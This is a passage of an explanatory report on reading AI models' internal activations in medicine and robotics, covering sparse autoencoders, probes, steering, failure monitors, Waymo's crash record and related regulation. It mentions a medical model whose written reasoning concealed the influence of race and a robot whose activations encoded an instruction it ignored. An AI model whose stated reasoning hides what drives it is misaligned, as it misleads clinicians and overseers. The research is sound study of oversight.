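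Ahsan and Wallace plausibly conclude that the written reasoning concealed the influence of race, but their intervention probably changed more than race. A feature that responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration may suggest violence directly, so strengthening it could raise the predicted risk independently of race. Changing only the stated race in the note would separate the two explanations. Basu and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B and found that the model detected 45% of hazards for white patients, 49% for Black patients and 37% for Hispanic patients. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance.

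Removing the feature reduced stereotyping in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the share to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%. In more realistic tasks, where the models had to reason about patients' notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias. So far, the feature has been more useful for suggesting what to test than for reducing the model's bias.

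### Naming features in scans

SAEs can also describe models that process only images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two image models' activations for 909,873 slices of CT and MRI scans. On tasks such as identifying anatomy, 10 features per model recovered up to 87.8% of the original AUROC of 0.907, which is a score of about 0.80. Guessing would score 0.5, or 55% of the original.

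A medical language model named the 100 most coherent features of each image model. A second copy then picked the right name from five candidates for 83 of one model's features and 70 of the other's, where guessing would get 20. The names covered body parts, types of scan and patients' characteristics. The dataset contained no diseased organs, so the test can't show whether the features would help find a tumour.

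*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a model of chest X-rays and found 21 features, including one for a sign of disease, fluid around the right lung, whose names let a model pick out matching images with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Only two of the original model's own dimensions did as well. The SAE had 16 times as many units to choose from, so these counts alone don't show that it is better, but the full distribution of scores did favour it.

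Names did much worse when researchers compared them with radiologists' reports. *MedConcept* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) took the 25 strongest named features for each abdominal CT scan and had a medical language model check them against the patient's report. The reports supported a median of 30 to 35% of the names on one dataset and less than 10% on the other, where the model judged over 80% to be contradicted or unsupported. Radiologists often leave out normal or minor findings, so an unsupported name may still be correct, but a doctor would have to check most of the names on such a list.

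Even physicians may disagree about a feature's name. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that responds to chest pain, a heart-tracing abnormality and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. One physician might call it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", two diagnoses that are treated differently. Metzger and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for auditing models and generating hypotheses, but warn that they can't establish that a model's recommendation is correct or safe.

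### A possible signal for Alzheimer's disease

Studying a model's activations can be useful to medicine without explaining any one patient's diagnosis. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a seven-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades' activations for loose DNA fragments in blood could detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine SAE features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine tracked fragment length. Earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on methylation, one of the chemical marks.

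The researchers could test this idea without the model. They computed 2,478 measurements of fragment length at different places in the genome, kept the 11 that were most consistently useful and fitted a logistic regression to them. They developed it on 81 people and tested it on 25 from another group. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a version based on methylation. A combination that also used estimates of which cells the DNA came from reached 0.84. The 95% confidence intervals for the fragment-length classifier (0.56 to 0.95) and the methylation classifier (0.29 to 0.79) overlapped heavily.

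A test on 25 people can't establish a biomarker, and Goodfire describes the work as an early proof of concept. Fragment length might reflect the disease or how the samples were collected. Some of the supporting evidence is also unclear, because the article describes the same feature in two ways. Fragment lengths lie along a curve in the activations that bends at 167 DNA letters, a length with known biological meaning, and the article calls this bend a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. Prima Mente is a Goodfire customer and, according to Goodfire, wanted to narrow down the possible signals on the way to regulatory approval.

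Still, other laboratories can now test the result without interpreting the model's activations, by measuring fragment lengths in new blood samples and checking whether they predict Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers had already studied fragment length, but the proposal to use it for Alzheimer's is new.

### Explanations or trials

Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Some people would judge medical AI the same way. In a 2021 article that Basu and colleagues summarise, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanations of medical AI offer "false hope", because they don't reliably show when a model is wrong. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design. Steerling-8B is an attempt at such a model, but it caught fewer hazards than Qwen, and changing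 its named concepts worked no better than changing random ones. These results are weak evidence against interpretable design in general, because they come from one model on one task.

Microsoft, for example, measured performance directly when it tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system solved up to 85% of difficult published cases. Physicians solved about 20%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they couldn't use textbooks, search engines or colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show how doctors would do in ordinary practice. Scoring the system didn't require interpreting its activations, but solving published cases can't show whether patients would end up healthier.

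A doctor also can't tell from a score of 85% which answers are wrong. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that explanations let clinicians check a model's decisions and spot bias or accidental patterns. They accept that explanations can be inaccurate, overwhelming or misleading, and want explanations in addition to clinical validation. Their review also cites gains from medical AI, such as a fall in reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds, but these figures measure the effect of using AI, not of explaining it.

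Trials also have a weakness, because a model can pass in one hospital and fail in another. In the PSF-Med tests, one fine-tuned version of MedGemma correctly answered 84% of questions about the American X-rays but 40% of those about the Spanish ones. A trial using only the American X-rays would have missed this. Reading a model's activations may suggest which changes of setting are risky, as the race feature suggested what to vary in a patient's notes, but confirming the risk requires a test on new patients.

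The two sides disagree less if explanations must also pass trials. Researchers could give one group of doctors a model's answers and another group the answers with explanations, then count how many of the model's mistakes each group catches. An explanation that sounds sensible whether the model is right or wrong wouldn't help doctors catch mistakes, and might lead them to trust mistakes. The same trial could test a probe that flags doubtful answers.

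### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a nonbinding draft from January 2025. It includes a sample model card, which is a short standard summary of a model, and advice on testing whether people can use a device properly. Basu and colleagues take the draft to mean that clinicians should be able to identify when a model errs. FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents it intends to publish as resources permit.

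FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a manufacturer agree on certain changes to an AI device with the agency in advance, so that it doesn't need a new submission for each one. Retraining can alter a model's activations, so a manufacturer that used a probe as a safety monitor would have to retest the probe afterward.

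The European Union's AI Act requires makers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices, to give users enough information to interpret the outputs, understand the limitations and oversee the system. According to Barbosa and colleagues, the Act doesn't prescribe a particular method of explanation. A company could therefore comply without decoding any activations, as long as its users can do these things.

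These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises, appeared on 24 July 2026 and, according to Cooley, took effect on 27 July. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The later date generally applies to medical devices because EU product law already covers them. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses, so a triage assistant could face the earlier date.

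The duties themselves may also change for medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the European Commission can now limit specific requirements of the Act where a sector's own law gives equivalent protection. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the sectors concerned. Manufacturers know the new dates, but the Commission could still decide that existing medical device law covers some of the explanations the Act would have required.

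## What the opacity means for robots and vehicles

A robot usually carries out its model's output immediately, whereas a doctor can reject a language model's advice. Some robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), transformers that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Since 2025, researchers have tried probes, steering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these models, mostly in simulation.

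### From camera image to movement

Suppose a robot arm receives the instruction "put the black bowl on the plate". The vision-language-action model (VLA) controlling it cuts each camera image into patches and turns every patch and every word into a vector. Many VLAs also take in the arm's current position. The vectors pass through the layers of a transformer already trained on images and text, and the model turns the result into movements.

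OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, outputs each movement as seven tokens. Three set the change in the hand's position, three set its rotation and one sets the gripper. Each token stands for one of 256 values. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, instead has a second transformer, the action expert, which reads from the layers of the first. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a smooth sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few movements, takes new images and runs the model again.

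To do this, the middle layers have to encode which object to pick up, where to put it, where the hand is and how much of the task is done. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to look for some of this information in four VLAs. Probes for the hand's position accounted for 81 to 100% of its variation, which is partly to be expected because most of these models receive the arm's position as an input. The next movement was harder to read, especially in data from real robots. *Progress Probes* (2026) reports that linear probes can also read how far the robot has got through its task.

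### Why movements are harder to read than words

The lenses used to find "spider" in a language model turn activations into words the model might output. A VLA outputs a motion, such as "three millimetres to the left", so Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that the logit lens doesn't transfer to VLAs. Researchers mostly have to work out what a feature means by comparing its activity with video of the robot.

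A robot's errors also affect its later inputs, because each movement changes what the camera sees next. The average attempt in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, lasts about 160 steps. If a robot had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it would finish only about 20% of attempts of that length.

Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with an SAE's reconstructions. At layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero because small reconstruction errors changed the movement tokens. The arm typically almost stopped moving, so the camera image stopped changing and the model kept giving the same output. In the same test, π0.5 succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer tried.

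Speed is also a constraint. A robot may need to make several decisions a second, which leaves no time for a verbalizer to write 500 tokens about each activation. Linear methods are fast enough. The one Buurmeijer and colleagues use to read and adjust activations adds about 1% to the model's running time.

### Steering speed and height

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) related neurons to words by applying the unembedding matrix to the neurons' output vectors, as the logit lens does to activations. Although VLAs are trained to output only movements, many neurons still mapped to groups of related words, at about the same rate as in the original vision-language model. The researchers collected neurons for ideas such as "fast", "slow" and "up", and fixed their activations at a chosen value while the robot worked.

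In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved 28% farther per step on average when steered with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, though the effect varied widely with the settings. The researchers also tested a related model, π0-FAST, on a real UR5 arm, ten times per setting. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" changed little. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unmodified model's movements, while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done. The test therefore shows that steering changed the model's output, but not that a steered robot would have finished the task more slowly.

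### Observability and controllability

Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from its outputs, and controllable if they can bring it to any chosen state through its inputs. Buurmeijer and colleagues adapt both ideas to activations. A property of the robot's behaviour, such as how high it lifts a bowl, is observable at a layer if one fixed function of the activation gives the property's value for every input. The property is controllable to a target range if one fixed rule for changing the activation brings its value into that range for every input. No real model meets these definitions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a model comes.

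Their method starts with a linear probe. If x is the activation averaged over all tokens, the probe's estimate of the property is

e = w·x + b.

If e is above the upper limit m, the controller adds the same vector to every token's activation:

u = (m − e) w / ‖w‖².

This is the smallest change that brings the estimate down to m. The same rule applies to a lower limit, and the controller does nothing when the estimate is already within range. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (0.2, 0.1), so e is 1. For a limit of 0.5, u is (−0.06, −0.08). The new activation is (0.14, 0.02), and the new estimate is 0.5.

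The estimate always ends up within the limits, but the robot's behaviour may still fall outside them. In simulation, π0.5 had to lift objects by at most 10 cm or by at least 20 cm. The controller improved compliance substantially, while rewording the instruction hardly helped. Clipping the commanded movements also worked well, so engineers may not need to read activations if they can state a limit as a height.

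It is harder to write a limit on movement that means "don't put the fork in the blender". The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice in tasks like this. The wine bottle test used 100 simulated attempts, and each of the other tests used 50 attempts per method on a real robot arm.

| Preferred choice | Unmodified π0.5 | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe and controller |
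|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass, not plastic, bowl for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are the clearest benefits so far from reading activations on a real robot. But 50 successes in 50 attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The researchers fitted each probe to attempts at the same task they tested it on, so the results don't show that a probe for the fork would detect a screwdriver. They acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

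### General skills or memorised episodes

A robot that has memorised its training episodes, rather than learned how to grasp bowls, may fail in a new kitchen. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish memorisation from general learning by examining a model's internal features. They called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised if it responded to one episode or scene. They labelled 30 features by hand for each training dataset and classified the rest using simple statistics, such as the share of episodes in which a feature was active.

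By this measure, 97% of the features in π0.5's vision-language layers were memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO. The share was 89% after fine-tuning on DROID, a more varied set of real-robot recordings covering 1,545 tasks. The general features had clear effects in simulation. One was active when the hand was above an object it was about to grasp. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the arm hovered above the object and never picked it up.

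Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute the high share of memorised features to Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged each step's activations over all tokens and so mixed image patches with planned movements. Ahmed and colleagues instead trained SAEs on each token separately. They named features from a fixed list, with names such as "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time the feature fired in new episodes. Many features passed this test, but none of OpenVLA's individual neurons or random directions did.

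Both groups could be right, because an SAE can contain many general features and still have far more that are tied to particular scenes. The naming test doesn't measure the proportion of each. But averaging seems to lose something important in π0.5. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that π0.5 succeeded in 81% of attempts when they replaced its activations with reconstructions from a per-token SAE, but in only 3% with an averaged one.

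Even when a feature is named correctly, an engineer also can't tell from the name whether raising its value will produce the named motion or the opposite one. When Ahmed and colleagues held OpenVLA's named features at a high value, the arm's movement matched the name for 12 of 14 kinds of motion. In π0.5, the feature named for movement in one direction made the arm move the opposite way.

### Replaying one task during another

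Grant and colleagues looked for memorised movements without relying on feature labels. They recorded the activations in π0.5's action expert during one task, then inserted them step by step while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the path from the first task. With two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, it did so only a little more than half the time.

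The researchers repeated the test on a real UR10e arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The arm switched to the inserted task in all 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never switched without the insertion. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 attempts the arm went to the old position, even when nothing was there.

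Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements as fixed positions in the workspace, and that this explains why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its numbers make it seem, because they inserted the activations at the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the model may already have turned "pick up the toy" into a specific path. Activations recorded there would lead to the old position even if earlier layers had located the toy correctly. Without the insertion, the real arm went to the moved object, so the model was using its cameras.

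Their linear probes identified, with over 99% accuracy, which kind of instruction a model had received. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 simulated attempts. An inspector who found the instruction in the activations could easily conclude, wrongly, that the robot was obeying it.

Jin and colleagues tested which features a robot depends on by removing them one at a time. They identified key moments, such as a grasp or release, from the arm's path alone, then ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. In simulation, removing one of OpenVLA's top five features lowered its success rate from 68% to 49% on average, while removing random features had no clear effect. Removing a single feature from π0.5's vision-language layers had little effect, but removing almost any highly active feature from its action expert stopped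 the robot from succeeding, whether or not the feature tracked those moments.

They also tried a real robot arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing some features left the arm farther from the correct chips, and the effect was clearest at the action expert's last layer. The researchers kept the changes small because stronger ones could cause large, sudden movements near people. How to choose a safe strength is still unsolved, which is a serious obstacle to using this kind of steering outside a laboratory.

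### Warnings before a failure

Monitoring carries less risk than steering because it doesn't change the robot's activations. The monitor in *Progress Probes* compares the robot's progress with that of successful demonstrations and needs no examples of failure. Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that tracks the features they named and reports which ones contributed most to an alarm. In simulation with π0.5, it separated failing from successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.991. A monitor that used the full activation scored 0.988 but raised twice as many false alarms.

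The results on a real arm were much worse, with an AUROC of 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups. Neither result was clearly better than chance. A variant that the researchers had chosen in advance did better, catching 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Detection was difficult partly because the operator stopped failing attempts early, so the recordings contained little of each failure.

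Two seconds could be enough to stop a robot arm. The monitor's explanations are less useful than its alarms. A language model turned each alarm into a short note, which gave the right type of failure for only 15 of OpenVLA's 48 failures and 3 of 8 on the real stove task. The researchers attribute the errors to a list of concepts that covers too few stages of a task.

### Waymo's crash record

A person deciding whether to allow a machine on public roads needs to know how often it will hurt someone. Crash statistics can show this, at least for conditions the machine has already driven in, but none of these studies can. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the most detailed crash figures.

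Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. They were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries, Waymo reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies roughly three crashes instead of about 58. With so few crashes, chance variation means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

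In an outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

This is much stronger evidence of safety than anyone has obtained by reading activations, and like a drug trial, it requires no theory of the mechanism. But it is weak evidence about very rare events. If a certain kind of accident has never happened in 270 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace such an accident could happen about twice a year.

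The statistics also apply only to some kinds of driving. According to analysts cited in Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Another car had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. The company also paused freeway rides in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving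 cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered them.

A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't appear in crash statistics, so cars with a good crash record can still be a real hazard. Maps, sensors, rules written by engineers or training data could have caused the incidents, so unread activations might not have been the cause, and reading them might not have prevented the ban. The cars' behaviour was reason enough for the department to act without knowing the cause.

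Reading activations might help predict what a robot will do in untested situations, but so far ordinary tests have usually revealed the behaviour first. For example, researchers moved objects a few centimetres and found that VLAs failed before Grant and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations. An explanation could still help engineers fix the fault.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union adopted its Machinery Regulation in 2023, and it is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that includes some uses of machine learning. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for one year. If a machine-learning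 system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm, an independent body must assess it.

A manufacturer could meet much of this without understanding a VLA, by letting the model choose the movements and relying on fences, speed limits and a separate stop circuit for safety. The regulation requires a record of decisions, but not a translation of activations into concepts. It is also debatable whether a model whose weights no longer change after training counts as "self-evolving".

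The main standards for road vehicles call for a safety argument supported by evidence. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a camera system fails to recognise an unusual obstacle. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, applies this approach to AI and covers safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard last issued in a third edition in 2023, calls for developers of autonomous products to provide a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. Developers can use evidence from activations in such an argument, but none of these standards requires a full account of the activations for approval. European Union rules from August 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report safety-relevant events once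 the vehicles are in use.

Aviation regulators come closest to asking for explanations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in March 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. Under the guidance, pilots and other users need information they can act on during a flight, while developers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how the system reached its output. A probe that reliably warned of a failure could help pilots and other users. Developers, certifiers and investigators need explanations that are true as well as plausible, and a monitor that names the wrong type of failure two times out of three would mislead an investigator more often than it helped.
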